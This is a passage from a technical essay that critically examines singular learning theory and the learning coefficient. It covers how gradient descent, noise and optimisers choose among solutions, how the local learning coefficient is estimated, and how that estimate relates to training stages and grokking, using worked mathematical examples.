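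K(f) ≤ K(map) + log₂(1/P(f)) + constant.

Rearranging this gives P(f) ≤ 2^(K(map) + constant − K(f)). If the map and the constant together take 20 bits, a function of complexity 100 has probability at most 2^(−80).

But this is only an upper limit, so a complicated function must have a low probability, while a simple function may have a high or a low one. Both versions of the polynomial have short descriptions and obey the bound, yet one gives the constant function a lot of parameter space and the other gives it almost none. Louis (2025) also contrasts polynomial fits with fully connected networks of 1,000 units per layer, and asks why the networks find solutions that work.

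The commenter thought that the open question is why neural networks have fewer "blind spots" than other simple maps. A blind spot is a simple function to which a map gives very little probability. Plots of probability against estimated complexity show that maps differ greatly in how many blind spots they have. The commenter thought that λ could help measure how much room a function has in parameter space, but that neither λ nor the coding bound explains why networks give room to so many useful functions.

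Skalse acknowledges part of this gap, saying that the evidence shows a bias toward simple functions under many measures of complexity but not which measure applies to a given architecture. For fully connected networks, he expects the measure to be close to the size of the smallest Boolean circuit that computes the function. He also assumes that real problems tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, which he says is a claim about the world that mathematics cannot prove.

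## How gradient descent chooses among solutions

Skalse's explanation also requires training to resemble a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data. But a training run follows one path from one starting point for a limited number of steps. Where it ends can depend on the starting point, the step size and the noise, as well as on the data, the model and the prior, which alone determine the posterior. A region's posterior weight doesn't affect the result if the path never comes near that region.

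### One training example and many fits

A model with four parameters is enough to show this:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂².

Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 2. All weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 fit it exactly, including (0, 1), (0.4, 0.8) and (2, 0). As with Skalse's polynomial and its single training point, the learning coefficient λ of the training loss is 1/2 at every fit, so λ gives no reason to expect one fit over another.

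Now start all four parameters at the same positive number α, so that the model outputs zero, and run gradient descent with very small steps. Each parameter grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to its input. Both weights then depend on a single number q, which starts at 1 and rises until the model fits:

w₁ = α²(q − 1/q) and w₂ = α²(q² − 1/q²).

If α is tiny, q has to become large, so q² is far larger than q and w₂ accounts for nearly all of the fit. If α is large, q stays close to 1, where q² − 1/q² is about twice q − 1/q, so the weights end up in the same ratio as the inputs.

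| Starting value α | Final weights (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.010, 0.995) |
| 0.1 | (0.097, 0.952) |
| 1 | (0.394, 0.803) |
| 10 | (0.400, 0.800) |

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved the general result for models of this form with any number of inputs. If gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a fit, it reaches the one that minimises

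Σ α²·Q(wᵢ/α²), where Q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

As α goes to zero, this becomes a preference for the smallest sum of absolute weights, which favours sparse solutions, where most weights are zero. As α grows, it becomes a preference for the smallest sum of squared weights. Woodworth and colleagues call the first limit the "rich" regime and the second the "kernel" regime, in which the parameters move so little relative to their size that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features.

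The difference can greatly affect generalisation. Suppose only 5 of 1,000 inputs affect the answer. Ignoring constants, the network needs about 5·log 1,000, or 35, examples from a tiny initialisation and about 1,000 from a large one. If the answer depends a little on every input, however, a preference for sparse solutions is the wrong one.

The relative sizes of the starting parameters also matter, but only in the kernel regime. If u₁ and v₁ start three times as large as u₂ and v₂, gradient descent from a large start reaches about (1.38, 0.31) instead of (0.4, 0.8), but from a tiny start it still reaches (0, 1).

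We can compare a Bayesian learner with these runs by giving each parameter a normal prior with standard deviation σ. When σ is tiny, the posterior concentrates near (0, 1), where gradient descent also ends from a tiny start. When σ is 10, more than half of the posterior probability lies where |w₁| > 20, whereas gradient descent from α = 10 ends at (0.4, 0.8). The two methods therefore agree only at the small scale, although λ is 1/2 throughout.

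Woodworth and colleagues saw similar transitions in matrix factorisation and in deep ReLU networks, though they had no theorem for the ReLU networks. They note that getting close to the sparse solution can require an exponentially small α, while a moderately large α is enough for the other limit. An experiment that starts from small, but not exponentially small, weights may therefore not reach the rich limit.

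In classification, longer training can remove the influence of the starting point. The usual losses never reach zero, so the weights keep growing and their starting values become negligible in comparison. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reviews a well-known case in which gradient descent on a linear classifier for separable classes converges to the direction with the largest margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. For deep linear networks, *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that unlimited training leads to the rich bias however large the initial weights are.

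However, "unlimited" is a demanding condition. Suppose we treat the single example as a classification problem with exponential loss, exp(−f). The ratio w₂/w₁ is then q + 1/q, which starts at 2 and grows without limit, so the direction of the weights approaches (0, 1). But if training starts from α = 10, the output is about 21,000 by the time the ratio reaches about 10, and the loss is around exp(−21,000), far lower than any ordinary training run reaches.

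### Step size and noise

Real training takes steps of finite size, which rules out some minima. If the loss near a minimum is ½hz², where z is the distance from it and h the curvature, a step of size η multiplies z by 1 − ηh. When ηh is above 2, this factor is below −1, and each step overshoots further than the last. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 2/η. Training is at the "edge of stability" when the largest curvature stays close to this limit.

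In the example with four parameters and squared error, the curvature at a fit is at least 8|w₁| + 32|w₂|. This minimum is 32 for (0, 1), 28.8 for (0.4, 0.8) and 16 for (2, 0). With η = 0.1, the limit on curvature is 20, so gradient descent could settle at (2, 0) but not at (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.8), the solutions it reaches with very small steps. We cannot tell from the limit whether training would reach (2, 0) or diverge.

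Noise can also make training drift towards flatter minima. Li, Wang and Arora studied this drift in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) for solutions that form a smooth surface. For example, a valley could have loss ½h(s)z², where s is the position along the valley floor, z is the distance from the floor and h(s) is the curvature across the valley. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, so the gradient there is zero. But noise keeps pushing the parameters off the floor, where the gradient along the valley is ½h′(s)z². Since z² is positive on both sides of the floor, gradient descent moves s towards lower curvature whichever way the noise pushes.

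The drift along the valley is slow, taking about 1/η² steps to cover a noticeable distance, while the jitter across the valley settles down in about 1/η steps. At a learning rate of η = 0.001, the drift takes about a million steps and the jitter about a thousand. Jumping to another basin generally takes a number of steps exponential in 1/η, so at small learning rates Li and colleagues look for an improvement within one basin.

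With label noise, which randomly perturbs the training targets, the drift lowers the sum of all the curvatures, which in the example is smallest at (2, 0). So tiny starting weights, large starting weights and label noise favour three different functions, although λ is the same for all of them. If the true weights are (0, 1) and new inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the flattest solution, (2, 0), generalises worst, with a mean squared error of 5, compared with 0.2 for (0.4, 0.8) and 0 for (0, 1).

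A single example exaggerates this problem. Because the second input is twice as large as the first, |w₂| counts four times as much as |w₁| in the curvature. With many examples in which all inputs are about equally large, the absolute weights count about equally, so low curvature means a small sum of absolute weights. Li and colleagues prove that label noise can then compensate for poor starting weights. To learn a model with κ relevant inputs out of d, SGD with label noise needs on the order of κ·log d examples, however large the starting weights. Without noise, gradient descent that starts in the kernel regime needs on the order of d examples.

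These theorems describe the limit of small learning rates. They assume that the number of curved directions is the same everywhere on the surface of solutions, which excludes the points where λ drops. The general result allows noise of any form, but the drift towards solutions with a low sum of curvatures is specific to label noise.

Unlike label noise, ordinary batch noise stops once a network fits every example exactly under squared error, because the gradient is then zero on every example and therefore on every batch. The drift stops too. Under cross-entropy the noise never stops completely, but it becomes very small once the network assigns probability close to 1 to the right answers.

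This also limits an argument in the blog post *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025). According to the post, SGD has an effective temperature equal to the learning rate divided by the batch size, and it cannot resolve differences in loss below a floor set by this temperature, even with infinite data. Parameters whose losses differ by less than this floor would be effectively singular for the optimiser. For a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100, the temperature is 0.001, roughly the tolerance of a posterior after 1,000 examples. The idea is useful because it replaces the limit ε → 0 with a definite scale. But the floor is permanent only if the noise persists, as it does when the network cannot fit every example.

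### Collapse onto smaller networks

Batch noise can also push a network into a configuration that uses fewer of its neurons. Surya Ganguli, a physicist at Stanford, presented this finding in a 2023 talk, *Stochastic collapse AND (explainable AI/neuro OR beating power laws)*, and his group published it that year as *Stochastic Collapse*.

The explanation starts from sets of parameters that SGD cannot leave. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming weights, outgoing weights and biases, every example gives both the same gradient, so they remain identical whatever the batches and learning rate. Similarly, if all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero and its activation function is zero at zero, those weights stay at zero. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs that could become identical.

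Random starting weights are never exactly in such a set, so something must draw the network in. Suppose w measures the distance from the set and each batch multiplies w by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average gradient pushes the network away from the set. But one step of each kind together multiply w by 0.9, and after 100 steps w is typically about 0.5% of its original size. The noise is strong far from the set and vanishes on it, so the network gets stuck there.

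Ganguli shows, using a continuous-time approximation of SGD, that collapse to a point in one dimension occurs exactly when the curvature of the loss plus the curvature of the noise strength is positive there. The point can be a local maximum of the loss if the noise grows fast enough around it. In higher dimensions, his group has a sufficient condition, but it only guarantees attraction from nearby.

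To see whether this happens from random starting weights, the group trained two image networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They clustered neurons by the similarity of their incoming weights and found large blocks of near-copies, which also had similar outgoing weights and biases. They then counted neurons as the same if their weights agreed to within 1%. By this measure, collapse in VGG-16 began at the layer where the width doubles from 256 to 512 channels, which fits the idea that SGD removes surplus neurons.

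Singular learning theory also favours solutions with spare neurons, but that preference comes from volume, and a solution with a lower loss outweighs it once there is enough data. Under stochastic collapse, SGD can stay at a saddle point with a higher training loss, and the learning rate affects how strongly it is held there. Ganguli reports that such saddle points can generalise better, which his group showed mathematically for linear networks. He gives this as one reason why a long initial phase with a high learning rate can help, even after the training loss has stopped falling.

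### Changing the optimiser

If the path matters, different optimisers should find different solutions, and they do even in a linear model without redundant parameters. Suppose we fit f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to the same example, starting with both parameters at zero. Gradient descent moves in the direction of the input and ends at (0.4, 0.8). Adam, a popular optimiser, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Without its running averages, Adam moves both parameters by the same amount and ends at (2/3, 2/3).

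The low-loss settings in this model form a straight strip of constant width. The two solutions therefore have the same λ, the same local volume and almost the same density under a standard normal prior, so only the optimiser distinguishes them.

Mingard, Skalse and their co-authors compared SGD with Bayesian sampling and concluded that the optimiser has only second-order effects on generalisation. The position paper *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the choice of optimiser affects the kind of solution a network learns as well as the speed of training, and that researchers should use this choice deliberately to build in the properties they want.

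*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that, on financial time series, where most of the variation is noise, optimisers that reached statistically indistinguishable test losses still selected different functions. To see how this can happen, suppose daily returns have variance 1, and two models make uncorrelated predictions with variance 0.001. Even if one model has found a real pattern and the other has found nothing, their average losses differ by only about 0.002. The standard error of this difference over 1,000 days is about 0.003, so the losses are statistically indistinguishable even though the models predict opposite market directions on half of the days.

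These results are compatible with Mingard and colleagues' conclusion, because an optimiser can have little effect on average accuracy and still determine which of several similarly good functions a network learns. Financial data are also an extreme case, because they contain so little signal that they rule out few functions.

For image networks, *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* cites earlier evidence that adaptive methods such as Adam can generalise differently from SGD even when both reach a low training loss. It also cites a dispute about large batches, which one group linked to sharp minima and worse generalisation. Another group attributed much of the gap to the number of updates and the length of the high-learning-rate phase. So a comparison at a fixed number of passes through the data may partly measure how long each network trained.

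A commenter on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* who was otherwise sympathetic to the theory thought the difference between SGD and sampling matters much more than many people realise. The commenter gave the example of modular addition, where networks sometimes memorise the training data even though a solution that generalises is available.

Random batches are probably not the main source of this difference, since full-batch gradient descent also beat random sampling in the binary networks of Pakman and colleagues. Any theory that attributes the choice of solution to noise has to explain why training works so well without batch noise.

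### A pull towards singular solutions

The most direct attempt to connect singular learning theory with training is to derive a preference for low λ from the motion itself. Larsson studies the equation

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is the training loss, B is random motion of equal strength in every direction (isotropic noise) and β is the inverse of the learning rate. One unit of time corresponds to 1/η² steps. As β grows, the parameters stay ever closer to the set where V is zero, and Larsson asks how they move along it.

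Take V = x₁⁴x₂², the earlier example of a loss that is zero on both axes, with λ = 1/2 on the x₁-axis away from the origin and λ = 1/4 on the x₂-axis. Suppose training starts at (1, 0), on the x₁-axis. Noise makes x₂ fluctuate quickly around zero. Because the loss is quadratic in x₂, the average of βV is 1/2, whatever the value of x₁. The gradient in the x₁ direction is 4V/x₁, so the average drift is −4·(1/2)/x₁, and

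dx₁ ≈ −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dB.

The pull towards the origin grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero. This motion is a Bessel process of dimension −1. It reaches zero after an average time of 1/2, or about 5,000 steps with η = 0.01, and cannot continue along the x₁-axis.

The parameters are then on the x₂-axis. The same calculation gives a drift of −1/(2x₂), which corresponds to dimension 1/2. This pull is weak enough for the process to pass through the origin, so it keeps moving along the x₂-axis forever, having gone from λ = 1/2 to λ = 1/4. In Larsson's general picture, the process moves through more and more singular parts of the zero-loss set and ends in the most singular part it can reach without leaving the set.

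The valley around the x₁-axis gets wider as x₁ shrinks, since the loss limits x₂ to a range proportional to 1/x₁². The parameters drift towards the origin because there is more room there. This drift should be expected from the volume argument, because isotropic noise makes gradient descent sample from a distribution proportional to exp(−βV). The new information is about the route the parameters take to the origin.

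The limit can also be misleading at realistic values of β. For V = x₁²x₂², the limiting process gets trapped at the origin, where the axes cross. But in a bounded region, the share of time that noisy gradient descent spends near the origin grows with β at the same slow rate as the posterior's weight there grows with n. Noisy gradient descent can therefore spend most of its time elsewhere.

Larsson proves that for each part of the zero-loss set where λ and the multiplicity are constant, the Dirichlet form, which determines the random motion, converges after rescaling. He states that this does not prove that the process itself converges. He also does not prove that the motions on different parts combine into a single process, although the descent to lower λ depends on this. The theorem also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

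The assumption about noise is probably the most serious limitation. Under label noise, x₂ fluctuates by the same amount everywhere on the x₁-axis, and the theory of Li and colleagues then gives a drift proportional to −x₁³ for V = x₁⁴x₂². This drift weakens near the origin, so the parameters approach the more singular axis ever more slowly and never reach it. Both kinds of noise favour the same direction, but only isotropic noise produces the strong pull. Larsson says that label noise is of particular interest but that his methods do not immediately cover it.

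Larsson's result also does not establish that the solutions found will generalise well. Watanabe's theorem concerns the λ of the population loss, while Larsson's process depends on the training loss on a fixed dataset, which can be flat where the population loss rises. A process drawn to the most singular part of the training loss could therefore reach a solution that generalises badly. Larsson lists the connection between his result and generalisation as an open problem.

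### Solutions with a barrier between them

Larsson's process moves along a connected set of solutions. If two sets of solutions are separate, noise has to carry the parameters over a barrier. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate how long this takes on average with isotropic noise at a low temperature ε:

average time ≈ C · ε^(λ − d/2) · (log 1/ε)^(m−1) · exp(h/ε).

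Here λ and m belong to the set where the process starts, h is the height of the barrier, d is the number of parameters, and C is a constant that depends on the starting set and the shape of the pass. With the barrier and the dimension fixed, the process stays longer when λ is lower. The formula depends on the starting set only through its volume at a loss tolerance of about ε.

The barrier usually matters more than λ. Suppose ε = 0.001 and two sets of solutions have the same constant C, but λ is 1/2 for one and 1 for the other. Training then stays about 32 times longer in the set with the lower λ, but raising the barrier of the set with the higher λ by only 0.0035 would cancel this advantage. If the two values of λ differed by 100, as they could in a large network, the barrier would have to be 0.69 higher.

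SGD may also be unlikely to reach a solution even if it would stay there for a long time. A run that starts near a solution with a high λ may remain there for longer than anyone trains. This may be why SGD never made the posterior's main switch in Chen and colleagues' toy model. Wang and Zhu's theorem doesn't cover that switch, though, because it applies only when both sets have the same loss.

The result also assumes an analytic loss, periodic parameters, exactly two separate sets of solutions, and a single ordinary saddle point through which all the lowest-loss routes between them pass. It gives the average time to switch between the sets, which does not by itself give the probability of a switch within a given number of steps. The two sets may also compute the same function, in which case switching does not change the network's predictions.

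### SGD as diffusion in a porous medium

Isotropic noise makes parameters spread like particles in a liquid, with a typical distance from the start that grows like the square root of time. Trained networks often move more slowly than that. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, compare late training to diffusion in a porous rock, where narrow passages and dead ends hold particles back. In the usual sign convention, their equation for the probability density p over parameters is

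∂^α p/∂t^α = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L),

where L is the training loss and γ sets the strength of the push towards lower loss. D is the diffusion coefficient, which measures how readily the parameters spread. The fractional time derivative, with α between 0 and 1, makes the spreading slower than in a liquid.

They describe the medium with two numbers, the learning coefficient λ and the spectral dimension d_s, which measures how much of the low-loss volume around a solution SGD reaches. By definition, the volume reached by time t grows like t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media then gives the typical distance travelled:

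R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ)).

They also approximate the diffusion coefficient as D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s), where ξ is the length scale over which they average the motion.

In a steady state the bracket in the equation is zero, which gives p ∝ exp(−γL/D). With γ = 1 and n training examples, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−nL), which is the steady state raised to the power nD. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior gives the posterior. SGD therefore samples from a tempered posterior, whose temperature depends on how accessible the region is.

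The step from the steady state to the posterior is simple algebra and works for any constant D, as Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge. The difficult assumptions come before that step: large batches, late training near a critical point, noise that a single coefficient can describe, and the existence of a steady state. Unlike the earlier abstract, the conference version's abstract qualifies the steady state with "if it exists" and limits the claim to "vanilla" SGD. Adam falls outside the theory because its spectral dimension can change during training.

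To test the theory, they estimated λ for several networks, measured how far the weights moved and fitted d_s. The last column of the table, calculated from their exponents, gives the factor by which this distance grows over ten times as many steps.

| Network | λ | d_s | Exponent of t | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
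| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 | 3.1 |
| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 1.01 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 | 1.01 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

The first three are small language models, which had already converged before this further training. The others are image networks, whose weights had almost stopped moving. The low learning rate in their final phase of SGD could explain this slowdown without reference to geometry.

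The fits are excellent, with r² of 0.98 or more, but they provide little evidence about λ. Hennick and De Baerdemacker obtained d_s by multiplying the measured exponent by 2λ, so any other value of λ would have changed d_s but not the fit. Their theorem that d_s is at most λ is equivalent to the exponent being at most 1/2, so the table confirms only that the weights spread no faster than ordinary diffusion. The better evidence for a role of λ is a strong correlation between average λ and total movement across many networks trained on MNIST with large batches and low learning rates.

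They also compared SGD with the posterior directly. They trained many identical small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, used SGLD to sample from an approximate posterior, and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured solutions with a low λ, but it put more weight on one cluster than the posterior did. After they corrected for accessibility with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

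This match is weaker evidence than the small number makes it seem, because they chose the value of ξ that brought the theory closest to the observed SGD distribution. The choice of ξ can also reverse how D changes with λ. If d_s = 2 and ξ = 0.5, D rises from 2 where λ = 3 to 4 where λ = 4. With ξ = 2, it falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Hennick and De Baerdemacker write that D is higher where λ is low, but this is true only when ξ is above 1.

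The steady-state formula also holds only within a region where λ is roughly constant. It describes how SGD spreads within such a region, but the comparison of clusters measures how often SGD ends up in one region rather than another with a different λ. A more convincing test would fix ξ on one dataset and use it to predict the cluster frequencies on another.

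## Learning coefficients measured in trained networks

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a trained image classifier or language model, so claims about such networks depend on an estimator that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Local Learning Coefficient*. The estimator randomly perturbs the trained weights and measures the average rise in loss.

### Turning a rise in loss into an exponent

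Suppose we sample parameters w near a solution w* with probability proportional to exp(−t·K(w)), where K is the excess loss and t is large. By the volume law, the integral of exp(−t·K(w)) shrinks like t^(−λ) as t grows, if we ignore the multiplicity. The average of K over the samples is minus the derivative of the integral's logarithm with respect to t, which is λ/t. Multiplying the average excess loss by t therefore gives λ.

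The estimator applies this to the training loss, with t = nβ and β = 1/log n:

λ̂ = nβ · (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

The samples come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²),

where ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the solution. The term with γ pulls the sampler back towards w*. Without it, the sampler could drift away along flat directions or end up in another basin.

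Lau and colleagues draw the samples with SGLD, starting at w*. Each step adds nβ times the negative gradient of the loss on a small batch of data to γ times the vector from the current weights back to w*. It then multiplies the sum by ε/2, where ε is the step size, and adds Gaussian noise of variance ε to every weight. After discarding the early steps, they average the batch losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ. Each sample takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training.

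When n = 10,000, nβ is 1,086. For the loss w², the samples have variance 0.00046, which is also the average loss, so the estimated learning coefficient is 1,086 × 0.00046 = 0.5, which is correct. For the loss w⁴, the average loss is 0.00023, which gives the correct estimate of 0.25.

These figures leave out the pull towards w*. With γ = 1 it makes almost no difference, but with γ = 100 the first estimate falls to 0.48 and the second to 0.10. A strong pull distorts the estimate most in very flat directions, which are what distinguish singular models. Multiplicity also causes error. For w₁²w₂² on the unit square, where λ is 1/2 and m is 2, the same calculation without the pull gives 0.39, and the error shrinks only logarithmically as n grows.

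In a direction where the loss is ½hx², the estimator adds

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to λ̂, instead of the 1/2 that the direction adds to λ. Wang and Murfet sampled a small language model with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. At these settings, a direction with curvature 10 adds 0.25 and one with curvature 1 adds 0.045. In practice, λ̂ is therefore a soft count of the directions in which the loss rises steeply enough for the sampler to notice. This supports Vaintrob's view that such estimates measure an effective exponent at one scale. It also means that λ̂ depends on curvature, although λ does not.

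The theory requires w* to be a minimum of the population loss. Researchers usually have only a minimum of the training loss, and during training they don't have even that. If the loss has gradient g at w*, the sampler drifts downhill, and an otherwise flat direction adds −(nβg)²/γ to the estimate. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 100 and g = 0.01, this term is −1, so estimates can be negative. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the estimator throughout training in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* and got stable results by making γ large enough. Such estimates measure how the loss behaves near the current weights, and they need not equal the learning coefficient of any solution.

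### Checks against exact values

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator against Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and the estimates closely matched it. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out a flaw in this test. The formula gives the lowest λ among all of a network's solutions, but Lau and colleagues used randomly generated solutions, which may have a higher λ.

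Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore constructed solutions with known coefficients. They started from weight matrices of zeros and ones, for which the ranks of the partial products determine λ, and then changed the coordinates between layers, which leaves λ unchanged. This gave them both a network's most degenerate solutions and more typical ones. They compared five samplers, using a million data points and 50,000 steps per estimate, and discarded the first 90% of the steps.

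Plain SGLD was very sensitive to the step size. In networks with about ten million parameters, its average error was close to zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of the runs broke down numerically. Two variants that rescale each weight's step, as the optimisers Adam and RMSProp do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked networks by learning coefficient more reliably, which matters more than absolute accuracy when researchers follow changes during training.

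The errors also depended on the kind of solution. In networks with up to about 10,000 parameters, SGLD estimated λ accurately at typical solutions but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam variants overestimated it at typical solutions. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. If training moves a network from a typical solution to a very degenerate one, part of the measured fall in λ̂ could therefore be error from the sampler.

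No theorem guarantees that these samplers work here. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows no faster than the distance from the solution. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the assumption fails whenever there is more than one layer. For example, with the loss w⁴, the gradient part of a step multiplies w by 1 − 2εnβ·w². If the noise moves w beyond 1/√(εnβ), each step overshoots zero by more than the last.

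Deep linear networks are also an easy case because their λ always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. They have nothing like w⁴, where a single such direction adds only 1/4, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the very flat directions for which a strong pull gave the worst estimate. In a four-layer language model, where no exact values are available, Hitchcock and Hoogland found that SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates without warning. Its RMSProp variant failed visibly when the step size was too large.

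### Training settings and stages

Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR-10, changing one setting of SGD at a time. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so λ̂ differed even between networks with the same training loss.

This is a correlation between two properties of finished networks, and sharpness might show the same correlation just as strongly. A high learning rate rules out the sharpest minima, and lower curvature lowers λ̂. Fan and colleagues found that smaller batches also led to larger local volumes. Lau and colleagues plot λ̂ alongside test accuracy and training loss, but not sharpness or weight size, so their plots do not show whether λ̂ adds information beyond these simpler measures.

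Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ̂ while training two transformers. One was a language model with about three million parameters and two layers of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier positions in a text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from example pairs, with new hidden coefficients for every sequence. The researchers smoothed each λ̂ curve and placed a boundary wherever it levelled off, which gave five stages per model. They then looked for changes in what each network did.

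| Model | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | forms induction heads, which continue a phrase that occurred earlier in the text |
| Language | after 17,000 | none found |
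| Regression | 0–1,000 | predicts zero whatever the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| Regression | after 320,000 | none found |

(A token is a word or part of a word.)

The match is good but partly retrospective, because Hoogland and colleagues chose the behavioural measures themselves and had many changes to choose from in a long training run. Similar stages did appear with other random seeds, which supports their result. They also found that statistics of the Hessian in the regression model did not show the same clear boundaries, which gives λ̂ an advantage over sharpness in at least one small network. But λ̂ shows only that something has changed, and researchers still have to find out what.

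The estimate of the learning coefficient λ fell during the third stage of the language model and during both stages in which the regression model got worse on large inputs. In the regression model, many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to other parameters and may explain part of the fall. The free energy formula allows λ to fall at constant loss, but the transitions usually used to illustrate it go from low λ to high λ as data accumulate. The theory of stages in deep linear networks also predicts only increasing complexity. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these falls is an open problem, and they leave the question of whether degeneracy causes the changes to future work.

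### General solutions that do not last

Carroll and colleagues used the trade-off between loss and λ to explain why their regression transformers first approached a general method and later memorised the training tasks. If the network had to store each task's eight coefficients as separate numbers, and each number added 1/2 to λ, memorising M tasks would add roughly 4M to λ, or 256 for 64 tasks and 4,096 for 1,024. As the number of tasks grows, this increase in λ and the shrinking difference in loss both delay the point at which memorising has the lower free energy. The network would then switch early with few tasks and might never switch during training with many, which fits the finding that a temporary general solution appears at intermediate numbers of tasks.

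However, gradient descent could produce the same order without any preference for low λ, because one regression rule takes less time to learn than a thousand separate tasks. The estimates of λ describe the two solutions and help explain the order after it has been observed. A stronger test would use λ and the losses to predict the training step at which the network starts to move away from the general solution.

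Specialising also has no fixed relation to λ. Carroll and colleagues' networks moved to the more complex solution when they specialised in a finite list of tasks. But Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, which had an unlimited supply of tasks, specialised in inputs of ordinary size, and its λ̂ fell.

### Grokking

Cullen and colleagues studied grokking, the late jump from memorising to generalising, in modular addition, using a network with one hidden layer of H neurons that square their input. They treat which of two solutions the posterior prefers as a separate question from when SGD moves between them, and use λ to answer only the first.

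Their formulas do not settle even that. For addition modulo a prime p, they describe early training by freezing the hidden weights and fitting only the readout weights to the labels. The memorising solution's λ then lies between p(2p−1)/2 and pH/2. For the generalising solution, their general formula for this kind of network gives H(3p−1)/2. Their main experiment had p = 53 and H = 1,024, which puts λ between 2,783 and 27,136 for the memorising solution and at 80,896 for the generalising one, so the generalising solution is the more complex of the two on these figures.

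The two values are not comparable, because the first leaves out everything the hidden weights contribute. The second is also too high for this task. It is based on the number of independent ways to change the function on arbitrary inputs, but modular addition has only 53² = 2,809 possible inputs, with 53 outputs each. At most 148,877 independent changes can affect the loss, so by the formula's reasoning λ can be at most half that, about 74,400. Cullen and colleagues treat their formula as a reference value and note that a trained network may have a lower λ if it effectively uses fewer distinct neurons. With 343 neurons or fewer, the formula would give less than 27,136.

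The measurements support the formula only loosely. The final λ̂ grew linearly with both p and H, as predicted, but the network has 3pH weights, so any quantity proportional to the number of weights would do the same. λ̂ kept growing with width even though networks of every width generalised, which suggests that a wide network does not just learn the small network's solution and leave the other neurons unused.

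The better evidence for a simpler final solution comes from 100 training runs with different seeds. On average, λ̂ rose to a peak while accuracy on new data was still poor, then declined as that accuracy climbed. Training accuracy hardly changed meanwhile. λ̂ is estimated from training data alone, so it could help researchers detect the transition without a test set.

Cullen and colleagues also measured sharpness by estimating the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvatures in all directions. The trace rose and fell together with λ̂ until the network had generalised, then rose again while λ̂ continued down to a plateau. They suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network while making the remaining directions steeper. So λ̂ gave different information from the trace after the transition, but the plots show no advantage for λ̂ in detecting the transition.

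Cullen and colleagues associate the falling λ̂ with larger volume, but the local volume that Fan and colleagues measured shrank during grokking. Both measurements may be right, because λ̂ estimates how volume scales with the loss tolerance, and this exponent can fall while the volume at one tolerance shrinks. If so, "the network moves to a larger basin" is not a good description of grokking.

### Why the network memorises first

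The posterior for a fixed dataset does not change during training. If it gives more weight to the generalising solution, it does so from the first step, so λ cannot explain why the network memorises first. Adding data would not make a Bayesian learner memorise first and generalise later either, because at equal loss the posterior favours the solution with lower λ at every dataset size large enough for the free energy formula to apply.

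Cullen and colleagues look at training dynamics instead. At first, the readout weights can quickly fit the labels using the hidden layer's random features. The hidden weights hardly move because their gradient mostly reflects noise and the peculiarities of individual examples. The hidden layer learns useful features only later, once this gradient gains a component that matches the structure of the task.

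A small model shows how speed alone can produce this order. Take ten training examples, all with target 1, and let the prediction for example i be

aᵢ + uv.

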